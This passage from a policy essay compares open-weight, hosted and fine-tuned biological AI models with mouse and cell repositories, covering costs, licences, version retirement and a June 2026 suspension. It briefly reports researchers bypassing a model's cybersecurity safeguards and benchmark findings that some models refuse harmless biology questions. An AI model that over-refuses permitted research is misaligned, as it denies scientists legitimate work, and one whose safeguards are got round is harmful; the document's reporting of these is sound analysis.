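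The ATCC results may be a better argument for funding services than for changing licences. In a rough calculation, Furman and Stern assumed that adding a material to a repository costs $10,000. For a typical article from a leading biology department, the deposit would bring about 17 extra citations in five years, at roughly $600 each. New research at such a department cost about $2,900 per citation. The gap was smaller for articles from other departments and larger for those in their sample, and citations are a crude measure of value. Still, if the same were true of models, public money might do more good maintaining and documenting existing ones than paying for a new one.

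Celera's genes are the best biological evidence for going further than the mouse agreements did. Celera's terms had held back diagnostic tests as well as papers, and the genes then passed into the public domain, where companies could use them without a licence. But the genes went straight from a restrictive contract to no restrictions, so Williams could not observe what would have happened under simple, cheap terms that left Celera some control. Her results therefore don't show that full release was necessary.

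There is still a reasonable case for the fifth premise. Any rule about who may have a tool will exclude some people whose use nobody foresaw. Furman and Stern give the example of *Thermus aquaticus*, a microbe scientists found in Yellowstone's hot springs in the late 1960s. It had no obvious practical use when the ATCC acquired it. More than 15 years later, Kary Mullis, who worked for a private company, used its heat-resistant chemistry to develop the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA that became basic to biotechnology. A rule that reserved the microbe for non-profit research could have kept it from him.

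This is a good argument against excluding companies and against asking researchers to justify each project in advance. It is a weaker argument for having no conditions, because the ATCC served the scientific and technological community, which included Mullis, rather than the whole public. The studies support simple, standard terms for researchers, probably including those in companies. Making weights available to anyone would need a further argument, for example that the burden of checking users outweighs the benefit, or that researchers need to modify and share models in ways that no manageable licence could permit.

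### What premises 3 and 4 depend on

Premise 3 depends on whether researchers who received the weights would have the computing power and skill to use them, and on how much they can already do through an API. Access terms could be the main obstacle for a biologist who wants to retrain the model on her own measurements, but no obstacle for one who needs only a few hundred predictions. The ATCC case suggests that researchers may also hold back because they don't trust a model's outputs, which a more permissive licence would not change.

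On premise 4, Murray and colleagues found that openness did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice, but companies that train models may respond to different incentives than the academics who made most of those mice. Cohen and Walsh point out that the ability to restrict access may encourage people to do research in the first place, and that the literature does not show how important this effect is. None of these studies measured harm.

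## Copying a model compared with breeding a mouse

Anyone who holds a model's weights can copy the file in minutes, but a biologist who orders an engineered mouse often has to wait for someone to produce it. Repositories keep many strains as frozen sperm or embryos, so technicians have to thaw them, implant embryos in foster mothers and raise the pups. The Jackson Laboratory's *Mouse Cryorecovery* page lists a minimum wait of 9 to 12 weeks for live mice and a typical yield of about 10 pups per attempt. For strains it froze itself, the laboratory guarantees that at least two pups will carry the wanted gene, so the customer may have to breed more before starting an experiment.

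### What a repository does

In the 1990s, many researchers sent engineered mice directly to one another, often without checking their genes or testing them for infections. In *The mutant mouse resource and research center (MMRRC) consortium*, Agca, Amos-Landgraf and colleagues (2024) describe how this made results harder to reproduce. NIH responded by funding a group of public repositories, of which there are now four. When a laboratory deposits a strain, one of the repositories compares the animals' DNA with the strain's description, rids the line of infections, freezes sperm or embryos, and confirms that these can produce live mice. This takes several weeks. NIH pays most of the cost of taking in a strain, and users pay modest fees towards distribution.

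The checks are necessary. The guidelines *Improving laboratory animal genetic reporting* cite a preliminary analysis in which one of these repositories found that about 40 per cent of 230 mouse lines did not match their names.

A weights file needs much less care than a mouse colony. Copies are identical, and a short calculation on the file shows whether it has changed. According to Arc Institute's *Evo 2* update, users downloaded versions of Evo 2, a genome language model from the non-profit institute and its partners, more than 100,000 times from one hosting site in about a year. By comparison, the four mouse repositories filled 20,225 orders in 25 years.

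However, download counts are a poor measure of follow-on research, much weaker than mouse orders. One script may download the same file every night, while someone who pays for a mouse probably intends to use it. The mouse orders led to at least 3,122 papers, about one for every six or seven orders. Evo 2's first paper had just over 200 citations after its first year, or one for every 500 downloads. Part of that gap exists because new papers take a year or more to appear.

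An intact file can also make bad predictions, and posting it online involves none of the testing that the ATCC did on its cells.

### The computing a model needs

The weights are non-rival, but the chips that run them are not. How much this matters depends on the model. Boltz-2, which predicts the structures of proteins and how strongly small molecules bind to them, is fairly small, while the largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters (weights). The hardware figures below come from NVIDIA's *Support Matrix* for Boltz-2 and *Prerequisites and Support Matrix for Evo 2 NIM*, and describe its own packaged versions of the models. The rental costs are based on $2 to $7 an hour for a single H100, a widely used AI chip, which is the range that *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) gives for most rentals.

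| | Boltz-2 | Evo 2, largest version |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | One with at least 48 GB of memory | Two H100s (80 GB each) or one H200 (141 GB) |
| Disk space | 80 GB | 110 GB |
| Rent on H100s | $2–7 an hour | $4–14 an hour |

Suppose a laboratory wants Boltz-2 to predict the structures of 1,000 pairs of proteins, each pair containing 600 amino acids in total. In a test on human protein pairs, NVIDIA found that the open-source code processed about 20,200 amino acids per hour on one H100 GPU. At that rate, the job's 600,000 amino acids would take about 30 hours and cost roughly $60 to $210. NVIDIA's faster software would cut the cost to between $20 and $70. Keeping a colony of engineered mice costs from a few thousand dollars to more than $10,000 a year, according to The Jackson Laboratory's *Efficient Mouse Colony Management*.

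Most biological models are closer in size to Boltz-2 than to the largest Evo 2. Epoch AI, a research group, catalogued 1,196 of them and found that most had between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 runs on a single 48 GB chip. For models of this size, a lack of technical skill is probably a bigger obstacle than the price of computing. To run Evo 2 locally, for example, a biologist needs a Linux system and compatible versions of NVIDIA's software, a compiler and Python.

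By contrast, keeping a large model in constant use on two rented H100s would cost about $41,000 a year, at $2.35 an hour for each chip. That was the hourly rate on a one-year contract in March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the rate had risen by almost 40 per cent in five months and that chips for rent by the hour had sold out. Biologists were competing with the largest AI companies for the same chips, so a lab that can copy a model's weights without waiting may still have to wait for chips to run it on.

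Developers can make a model easier to run. Arc Institute now offers a version of Evo 2 with half as many parameters, which it describes as equally capable and twice as fast. Another group compressed Evo 2 to study how DNA folds inside the cell, and cut the time and memory needed for that task by a factor of 500.

Posting a model's weights therefore removes the wait for the tool and lets it reach far more people than a repository could serve, but it removes only some of the barriers to access. The mouse agreements had a similar limit, since researchers who could get cheaper mice still needed somewhere to keep them. But most researchers who wanted those mice presumably had an animal facility already, whereas many biologists who might want a large model have neither the chips nor a programmer. A percentage gain measured among the mouse researchers is therefore likely to be too high for these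 biologists.

### Releasing the outputs

A developer can avoid the computing problem by running its own model and publishing the results. Google DeepMind did this with the European Molecular Biology Laboratory when they built the AlphaFold database, which holds millions of predicted protein structures. A biologist can look up a protein and download its predicted structure without running the model.

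Romasanta, Wareham and Pujol Priego (2025), in *The Impact of Research Data Infrastructures*, compared 659 papers that cited only the AlphaFold database with 13,049 that cited only the original AlphaFold paper. The database papers were more often about drug discovery and disease, and less often about machine learning. After matching each database paper with one from the other group by year and, where possible, journal, they found that the database papers involved fewer organisations on average (4.9 against 5.6). They tentatively suggest that ready-made structures reduce the need for large collaborations to run the model.

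The evidence for this is weak. Of the papers that cited the database, 80 per cent cited both sources, and these involved 5.6 organisations on average, the same as papers that cited only AlphaFold. The difference in topics is also hard to interpret, because people who develop prediction methods would naturally cite the method. The study shows what kinds of work draw on the database, but not how much of that work would have happened without the database.

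The practical advantage is clearer, because a structure from the database costs its user almost nothing and the developer does not have to hand over the model. In May 2026 the non-profit Biohub (2026) released a similar resource with 1.1 billion predicted structures. Researchers still need to run a model if they have just designed a new protein or want a combination of molecules that these collections don't include.

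### Stopping the supply

A repository that learns of a problem with a strain can stop shipping it, but it can't take back the mice it has already sent, and their owners can breed more. But each colony needs space, money and regular genetic checks, and the repository knows where it sent the animals. Without new mice from the repository, many colonies would probably die out or drift away from the original strain within some years.

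A weights file costs almost nothing to keep and does not degrade, so any copies left after a takedown work as well as the original. A law against using the model would mostly affect law-abiding users. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, made this point about Chinese open-weight models in the summer of 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, he said a ban would do little about the real threat because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses."

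Owners of hosted models can withdraw them much faster. After an order from the US Commerce Department on 12 June 2026, two of Anthropic's models went offline worldwide for 18 days. *Model Panic*, an article from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours open models, uses the episode to warn about relying on hosted models. The warning is fair, because any researcher using one of the two models at the time had to stop or switch, even if their work was harmless.

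### A step that cannot be undone

A hypothetical example shows why an irreversible release needs stronger evidence. Suppose a laboratory already offers a model through an API and is considering posting the weights. Compared with the API alone, posting them would add research worth 10 units in each of two periods. There is a 10 per cent chance that the weights enable serious misuse, causing 60 units of harm per period. Tests will show whether they do by the start of the second period.

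| Choice | Period 1 | Period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post now | 10 − (0.1 × 60) = 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Wait, then post if harmless | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 |
| Post now, recall if harmful | 4 | 9 | 13 |

Posting now passes an ordinary cost-benefit test because its value of 8 is above zero. Waiting is still slightly better because it keeps open the choice not to post. The policy in the third row would be best, but it isn't available for model weights.

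Let *p* be the chance that the weights are harmful. If the laboratory could recall them, posting now would be right whenever 10 is greater than 60*p*, or *p* is below 1 in 6. Without recall, posting now is worth 20 − 120*p* and waiting is worth 10 × (1 − *p*), so posting now is right only if *p* is below 1 in 11. The possible gains and losses are the same in both cases, but without recall the laboratory needs to be more confident that the weights are safe before it posts them.

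Staged release applies this reasoning by starting with narrow access and widening it as results come in. A developer can move from an API to open weights later, but not back. Each stage has to last long enough to produce useful results. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its language model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 (The Next Web, *Moonshot unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open AI model*) and posted the weights on 27 July (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). Eleven days is very little time for outsiders to test a model and for the developer to act on what they find.

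Supporters of immediate release reply, correctly, that delay also sets back research. In the example, the model is harmless in nine cases out of ten, and in those cases waiting loses 10 units of research with no benefit. Williams's study of Celera's genes suggests that researchers may not make up such losses later. If posting added 15 units of research per period instead of 10, posting now would be worth 18 and waiting would be worth 13.5.

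The case for waiting also depends on how good the tests are. If they caught only half of harmful models, waiting would be worth 6.5, less than the 8 from posting now. They would have to catch at least 80 per cent for waiting to be better. A laboratory that posted the weights a period later without running any tests would get 4, the worst result. Waiting is therefore hard to justify unless someone uses the time to study the model, including what it can do after fine-tuning.

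### When a close alternative exists

These calculations assume that people can't get the same abilities elsewhere. If they can, posting the weights carries less marginal risk and also adds less to science. In the example, posting adds 10 units of research and 6 units of expected harm per period. Suppose another open model already supplies 80 per cent of both. Posting then adds only 2 units of research and 1.2 of expected harm. The ratio is the same, so the other model's availability isn't in itself an argument for release, but the expense of checking users is harder to justify because less is at stake. If the other model instead supplies 80 per cent of the research but only 20 per cent of the misuse, posting adds 2 units of research and 4.8 of expected harm, and the laboratory should not post the weights.

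AlphaFold 3 has close alternatives. Its terms forbid commercial use, but a drug company can use Boltz-2, which NVIDIA describes as an open-source model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the biotechnology company Recursion. Biohub released another open model, ESMFold2, in May 2026 and reports that it leads standard tests on how proteins bind to one another. AlphaFold 3's restrictions therefore hinder research less than they did when nothing similar was available, and give Google DeepMind less control over who can predict structures.

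Alternatives appeared here partly because the training data were public. The Protein Data Bank, a free archive of measured structures, was the most common training source in Epoch AI's catalogue, and Epoch AI thinks progress in biological AI depends more on data than on computing power. A model trained on a company's private measurements would be much harder to replace. Alternatives may also become easier to make. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has tested whether AI coding agents can re-create published biological tools.

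Among general-purpose models, Kimi K3 is a good example of a partial substitute, because it gave users a close alternative to the leading closed models for science questions but not for hacking. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page reports a score of 93.5 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 92.6 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 94.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, two leading closed models at the time. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test across many subjects, it scored 43.5 per cent without tools, against 53.3 for Fable 5. AISI and its American counterpart found that it trailed the leading closed US models at hacking, and The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that it was also well behind in mathematics.

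Few laboratories could run Kimi K3 themselves. It has 2.8 trillion parameters stored at about 4 bits each, so the weights alone take up roughly 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 18 H100s. Most biologists would have to use it through someone else's API, so they would be switching from one hosted model to another.

R Street argues that restricting American models just sends users to Chinese ones such as GLM 5.2, an open-weight model released the day after the June shutdown. But if GLM 5.2 is as good as R Street suggests, researchers who switched to it lost little. The argument is stronger as a warning that American companies could lose customers than as evidence that restrictions harm science.

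Open alternatives to a closed model also take time to appear. AISI found that GLM 5.2 and another recent open model matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If biological abilities spread at a similar speed, which nobody has shown, withholding a model's weights would delay misuse by months rather than years.

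## Using a model through an API without holding it

A biologist who uses a model through an API receives its results but never has a copy of the model. The nearest counterpart in biology is a service laboratory, which runs a customer's sample on its own equipment and returns the data. Sequencing centres do this with DNA, and contract laboratories test customers' compounds in mice kept on site. The customer doesn't need a sequencer or an animal facility, but can only order what the laboratory offers and has to trust that it did the work properly.

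The mouse study did not test an arrangement like API access. Academics either obtained the animals or went without, and DuPont never ran other people's experiments for a fee while keeping the mice itself. The estimate of 30 per cent therefore does not directly measure how much a service would have achieved. Cre-lox mice would have suited a service badly, because biologists crossed them with their own strains and so each project needed different animals. Models suit a service better because an API can answer in seconds and a language model accepts any question a user can write, though a specialised model's API accepts only the kinds of input its owner supports.

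### What an API gives its users

The owner of a hosted model pays for the chips. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for the company's leading public model. A laboratory that used the model to read 2,000 papers of 10,000 tokens each and write 500 tokens about each one would pay $160 for the input and $40 for the output, or somewhat more if the model reasons at length before it answers.

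Low entry costs seem to spread use more widely. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology published since 2018. It measured how unevenly institutions used each kind of model, on a scale from 0 (equal use) to 1 (all use at one institution). In 2026, closed models and small open-weight models both scored 0.82 to 0.83, while open-weight models with more than 70 billion parameters scored 0.90. Use of closed models was also least related to a country's wealth, as one would expect if users don't have to buy hardware. These are only correlations, from a field whose researchers can program. Biologists without that skill may gain even more from a hosted model.

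An API is also often the only way to use the strongest models. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, searched biomedical abstracts for the 50 most-used language models and found 8,931 mentions. Commercial closed models made up 77.7 per cent of these, although researchers could have downloaded open-weight alternatives for free.

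Finally, the owner has a record of who asks for what, which helps it detect misuse. Nobody has such a record for a downloaded file. If owners shared these records with economists, they could measure follow-on research better than they can with download counts. The drawback is a loss of privacy. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to bypass its safeguards. A group working with patients' records or an unpatented compound may be unwilling or legally unable to send them to another company.

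### Versions that change or disappear

OpenAI's withdrawal of Codex, a model that writes computer code, was an early example of the risk to research. The company had offered Codex as a free trial service since 2021, according to *Opening up ChatGPT* (2023). In March 2023, it gave three days' notice that support would end. The AI Snake Oil newsletter article *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts and called this a likely undercount. After complaints, OpenAI let researchers apply to keep using Codex for a limited time. At the time, it kept fixed versions of its newer models available for only three months.

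Providers now keep some versions for longer. Wolfrath and colleagues used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o in their own 2026 analysis. But models still become unavailable quickly by scientific standards. About 42 per cent of the mentions in their sample involved a model that its owner had retired by the time of publication or would retire within two years. Where a retirement date was known, the median gap between publication and retirement was 538 days. Mouse repositories, by contrast, can revive a strain from frozen embryos many years later. Wolfrath and colleagues excluded protein models, so their figures describe language models rather than specialised biological tools.

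Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern in language research. Of the 20,575 papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 34.3 per cent had used at least one version that its owner had shut down by June 2026. Many of these papers also used other models, so researchers could still repeat part of the work. But in 1,348 papers, or 6.6 per cent, every closed model from these companies had been shut down, so nobody can check those results by running the same models again. Authors also made checking harder, since only 14 per cent of mentions of closed models gave an exact version. Wolfrath and colleagues want journals to require the exact version, just as clinical studies report the lot number of a drug.

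Changing a model in the middle of a project can do more damage than retiring it, because the researchers may not notice the change. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) followed GPT models for 18 months on the same task, predicting an electrical property of materials. It warns that providers may alter a model without telling its users.

Replacing a hosted model partway through a medical study could distort the results. Suppose a hospital uses such a model to find reports of a drug reaction, and 20 per cent of the reports describe one in each year of the study. In the first year, the model finds every real case but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other reports, so it flags 20 + (0.05 × 80) = 24 per cent of all reports. The owner then replaces it with a version that still finds every real case but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others, so the second year's total is 28 per cent. The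 hospital would report a rise of four percentage points that never happened. The original model would have flagged 24 per cent in both years, which is too high but correctly shows no change.

### Which research a closed model can support

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that closed models are generally unsuitable for research that aims to learn about the models themselves. One reason is that their versions are unstable. Another is that an API often combines the language model with hidden instructions, filters or a web search, so researchers can't tell which part produced a result. They call this the credit assignment problem.

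Anthropic announced an extreme case of this when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. The company said that certain safeguards against using the model to develop competing models would "not be visible to the user" and would make Fable 5's answers less effective (quoted in Willison, 2026). It expected them to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Its safeguards for biology were visible from the start, but users of any closed model have to rely on the owner to disclose such safeguards.

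The third problem is that most closed models return only text. Someone who runs an open-weight model can also see the probability it gives to every possible next token. A doctor testing a model for diagnosis could use these probabilities to see whether its second choice was nearly as likely as its first. Asking a closed model to state its confidence is a poor substitute, because the number it writes may not match its actual probabilities.

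Michaelov and colleagues conclude that the seriousness of these problems depends on the aim of the research:

| Aim | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Enough | Enough |
| Generate answers that researchers can verify | Enough | Enough |
| Measure how well a model performs | Only if the version is stable | Enough |
| Compare models | Only if users can also separate the model from the software around it | Enough |
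| Explain a model's behaviour from its outputs | Only if the owner also supplies the missing information | Enough |
| Explain it from the model's internal workings | Not enough | Sometimes enough |

Much of biology belongs in the second row. If a model proposes 50 enzyme variants and a laboratory measures how well each one survives heat, the measurements are valid whichever version of the model proposed the variants. The hospital's study is closer to the third row, because its conclusion depends on the model's error rate. The hospital could protect the study by having doctors check a sample of reports from each year. Michaelov and colleagues also say that researchers generally shouldn't choose a closed model over an open-weight one on reported performance alone. This is sound advice for studies of models, but a biologist who can test the proposals in the laboratory has a good way to find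 out which model is more useful.

Michaelov and colleagues propose that owners of closed models let users select an exact version, keep old versions available long enough for most comparisons, and give trustworthy assurances that they will do both. Owners could also offer the language model without the surrounding software, or let users control more of that software. GPT-4o already comes in dated versions, but Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that offered the required features with such assurances. Until one does, they advise authors to report the approximate version and the date they used it.

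Another option is to use an open-weight model through someone else's API. The researcher still needs no chips, and if one host drops the model, another can run the same file. Michaelov and colleagues say such services resolve the versioning problem, which is slightly too optimistic because Dong and colleagues point to evidence that some APIs serve a different model from the one they name. Still, the option shows that many of the problems come from closed weights rather than remote use.

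### The suspension of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order. The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted at the time, so most of what the public knows about it comes from Anthropic.

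The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, while its other models stayed available. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic maintains that weaker models could find the same software flaws. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that Fable 5 was back online worldwide on 1 July.

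When the service returned, it had a new filter that Anthropic had trained to block the reported technique. The filter also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding, so a scientist who ran an analysis on 11 June and repeated it in July could have got a different result from the same underlying model.

Research that depends on a hosted model can thus stop within hours for reasons unrelated to the research, and the model's owner may be unable to prevent it. A laboratory that already held a model's weights could have kept working if a hosting company had received a similar order. The threat of interruption may also matter when no interruption happens. In an August 2026 letter, five senators argued that customers who can't predict their access will plan around that uncertainty, for instance by keeping American models out of critical work (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). This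 resembles the hold-up risk that DuPont's patents created, because people who fear losing a tool are less willing to build on it. However, the senators were making a prediction and had no measurements of researchers' behaviour.

The 18-day suspension of the two models can't show how much research output is lost when a hosted model disappears. The models had been out for only three days, so few projects could have depended on them, and most users could switch to another model. Papers also take months or years to appear, so such a short gap wouldn't be visible in yearly citation counts.

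### Refusals of legitimate biology

An API can be working normally and still refuse a biologist's question. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, measures this with a benchmark of 542 prompts written by experts, which Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe. It has three tiers:

| Tier | Prompts | Who should get an answer, according to SecureBio |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | 249 | Nobody, apart from specially vetted safety testers |
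| Dual-use research | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Harmless biology, including questions close to risky topics | 144 | Everyone |

In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, Marshall and colleagues gave each prompt to 52 models ten times. Most models answered more than 98 per cent of the harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered the fewest, at 76.3 and 78.7 per cent, and mostly refused questions close to the risky topics. Marshall and colleagues therefore describe excessive refusal as a problem in a minority of models.

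The scores can change after a model's release. When Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July 2026, weeks after the first test, three models' scores had moved by 12 to 28 percentage points on the two riskier tiers, some up and some down. Their scores on harmless prompts had barely changed. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) later found that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3 per cent of 144 harmless prompts on 29 October and 56.7 per cent on 5 November. It refused nearly all the risky prompts both times. SecureBio attributes the change to filters around the model.

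The benchmark deliberately includes many questions close to the boundary, so these percentages don't measure how often a model refuses ordinary laboratory questions. They also don't measure how well a model serves a virologist with a legitimate need for answers to middle-tier prompts, because a model scores better if it refuses those prompts from the general public. The low result for Opus 5.5 still matters because access to the strongest models is one of the main reasons to use an API.

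Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) provides stronger evidence. The company explains that at launch it blocked Fable 5 from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model, because its tests suggested that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. An update in August cut these diversions by about 85 per cent, but questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not "yet usable for professional biology research" and promised separate access for vetted researchers.

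In a small comparison from September 2026, *Asking open models about molecular biology*, Constantinides and Quick asked several models to research how saponin, a soap-like compound, breaks open human cells. Laboratories use it to remove human DNA from a patient's sample before they look for microbes. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered, and Quick, a molecular biologist, gave their reports marks between 60 and 85 per cent. The comparison used a single prompt, and Quick both wrote it and graded the answers, so we can't use the result to rank the models or tell how often they refuse. But the two researchers used the open-weight models through an API as well, so remote use alone does not explain the refusal.

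### How much of the mouse gain an API could deliver

A low-cost API with standard terms could match the main changes the mouse agreements made: a short form, a small fee, a ready supplier and no claim on academics' discoveries. It would probably be especially helpful to new researchers, because they would not need their own chips or much programming skill. It would help less with projects that need the model's weights, and with uses that the owner did not foresee or that its filters block. This loss matters because the spread of research into new topics was one of the mouse study's better-supported findings.

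The invented figures below show how these limits combine. They give the share of the research gain from freely available weights that an API might deliver, assuming that every project contributes equally and that researchers can run the weights.

| | Ordinary genetics | Virology |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that need only the model's outputs | 80% | 80% |
| Of these, projects whose requests the model answers | 95% | 40% |
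| Of these, projects whose leaders are willing to depend on the API | 85% | 85% |
| Share of the gain delivered | 65% | 27% |

If fixed versions and guaranteed access raised the third row to 95 per cent, the API would deliver 72 per cent of the gain in genetics but only 30 per cent in virology, where refusals are the main obstacle. Many biologists lack the means to run the weights, so an API could give them more than a download would. A cheap API could therefore plausibly provide most of the benefit in fields where researchers need only outputs and filters rarely block requests, but it would provide much less in fields close to dangerous topics.

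Under a useful guarantee, the owner would date each version, keep it available for several years and give long notice before retiring it. Keeping models available becomes more expensive as their number grows, but the owner could cover this by charging more for old versions. For models that do disappear, Dong and colleagues want authors to publish the saved outputs, name an open-weight substitute and report how it performed, or state that exact replication will be impossible. Saved outputs let others check the original analysis, but don't show what the model would have done with new data.

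A model's owner can't sensibly promise to leave its safeguards unchanged for years, because someone may find a dangerous gap in them. The owner could instead keep the weights fixed, log each change to the filters, and tell users whenever a filter intervenes, as Anthropic does when it blocks a Fable 5 request. Researchers could then identify the affected results. A contract also would not have kept Fable 5 running on 12 June. A laboratory whose work can't stop needs a second model that it has already tested, preferably an open-weight one that several companies can host.

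## Fine-tuning and the tool maker's claim on what others build

A biologist with her own measurements often wants to fine-tune an AI model on them as well as query it. Engineered mice are a close precedent. A Cre-lox mouse is of little use until someone crosses it with another line, and developers of foundation models expect users to adapt them to particular tasks. In both fields, owners have tried to control what users make from the tool.

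### Crossing mice and tuning models

To find out what a gene does in the liver, a biologist can start with two lines of mice. In one line, lox sites flank both copies of the gene. In the other, each mouse carries one copy of an added gene that makes Cre only in liver cells. When she mates the two lines, every pup inherits one flanked copy of the gene, and about half also inherit Cre. The pups with Cre still have one normal copy of the gene, so she mates them with the first line. About a quarter of the next pups have Cre and two flanked copies, so their livers lack the gene. The breeding takes at least three months, and she has to test every pup's DNA.

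Fine-tuning trains a model further on new examples, such as measurements of heat tolerance in one family of enzymes. After many small changes, the user has a new set of weights. Ideally, the new model retains what the original learned about proteins in general but makes better predictions about this family.

In both cases, the user combines a general tool with something the tool's maker doesn't have. Restrictions on adapting the tool therefore block work that the maker could not have done alone.

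However, a tuned model spreads much faster than a new mouse line. A colleague who receives the mice has to breed them again for each further change, but she could copy the model in minutes and start tuning it the same day. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an August 2026 count of more than 150,000 published models that users had derived from Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Many of these probably had few users, so the number is better evidence of how easy adaptation is than of how much research came from it.

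A model's owner can also sell fine-tuning without sharing the weights. The customer uploads data, the owner trains a private version on its own computers, and the customer queries that version through an API. This suits a laboratory that only needs better predictions. But the customer can't inspect the tuned weights, move them to another host, or keep using them if the owner withdraws the service.

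The customer also has to hand over its data, which a drug company may refuse to do. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* describes a way around this. The company Apheris is building a "federated" version of OpenFold 3, an open structure predictor. In federated training, each participant trains on its own data and shares only the changes to the weights. Only the drug companies whose data is used in the training will receive the tuned model.

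### What DuPont claimed

DuPont's reach-through claim gave it a share of the revenue from inventions that users made with an OncoMouse. Users also paid about five times the price of other laboratory mice for the animals, according to a book cited in The Harvard Crimson's *Patent Pending* (2016). *When Ideas Are Not Free* (Murray and Stern, 2007) reports that DuPont also asked to review publications early. Other companies asked for a right of first refusal, meaning the first chance to license whatever a university discovered with their materials. The National Academies' *Finding the Path* (1999) describes reach-through rights as often the greatest obstacle for universities in negotiations over such materials.

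Suppose, for example, that a treatment will bring in revenue of 100 and cost 60 to develop, for a profit of 40. A 10 per cent royalty on revenue, agreed in advance, reduces the profit to 30, so the project still goes ahead. If the project depends on five tools and each owner takes 10 per cent, the developer loses 10 and won't start. A single owner can also stop the project if it doesn't agree its royalty in advance. Once the developer has spent the 60, finishing the project is better than abandoning it for any payment below 100, so the owner could demand far more than the profit. A developer who foresees this hold-up won't start either.

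DuPont rejected the criticism. One of its directors told CBS News that the company had 170 licences with non-profit organisations and 24 commercial agreements. According to The Vindicator's *Cancer research clashes with commerce over mice*, DuPont officials also said that non-profit researchers without commercial ties could get a free licence and exchange mice with each other. But Robert Cardiff, a medical professor at the University of California, Davis, told CBS News that free academic use didn't solve the problem. He said most academics ignored DuPont until they wanted to turn a finding into a treatment and needed a company's help.

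The limits that remained on Cre-lox mice and their offspring after 1998 were narrower. Under the NIH memorandum, they covered only material that contained Cre or lox DNA, which a DNA test could detect, and they lasted only as long as DuPont's patents.

### What model licences claim

Current licences for biological models generally restrict users in ways other than charging a royalty. The table compares DuPont's terms with those of three models whose weights academics can obtain.

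| | Commercial use | Training other models | Passing on adapted versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OncoMouse, before 1999 | DuPont takes a share of revenue | Not applicable | Restricted |
| Cre-lox mice from NIH, after 1998 | Needs a licence and a fee | Not applicable | Needs DuPont's agreement |
| AlphaFold 3 | Forbidden | No similar structure predictors trained on its outputs | Forbidden outside the user's organisation |
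| AlphaGenome | Forbidden | Forbidden unless the terms expressly allow it | Allowed for non-commercial use |
| ESM3-open | Forbidden, including all drug discovery | No other language models, structure predictors or similar models trained on its outputs | Allowed for non-commercial use |

AlphaFold 3 has the narrowest ban on training but the strictest rules on adaptation. According to Understanding AI, scientists may not fine-tune it at all. The equivalent for a Cre-lox mouse would be a ban on breeding it. Academics may publish and adapt the model's predictions, but Google DeepMind requires them to pass its output terms on to later users.

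The ESM3-open licence is closer to a reach-through claim. EvolutionaryScale limits both the model's outputs and "any derivative sequences or molecules" to non-commercial use. If a university group designs an enzyme with the model and then spends two years improving it in the laboratory, it still cannot use the improved enzyme commercially without a separate agreement. Under a royalty, the group would at least have known what it owed. Instead, it must seek the agreement after doing the work, when EvolutionaryScale's bargaining position is strongest. Users may also train ESM3-open and its derivatives, but not rival models, on the outputs, so improvements stay within one model family.

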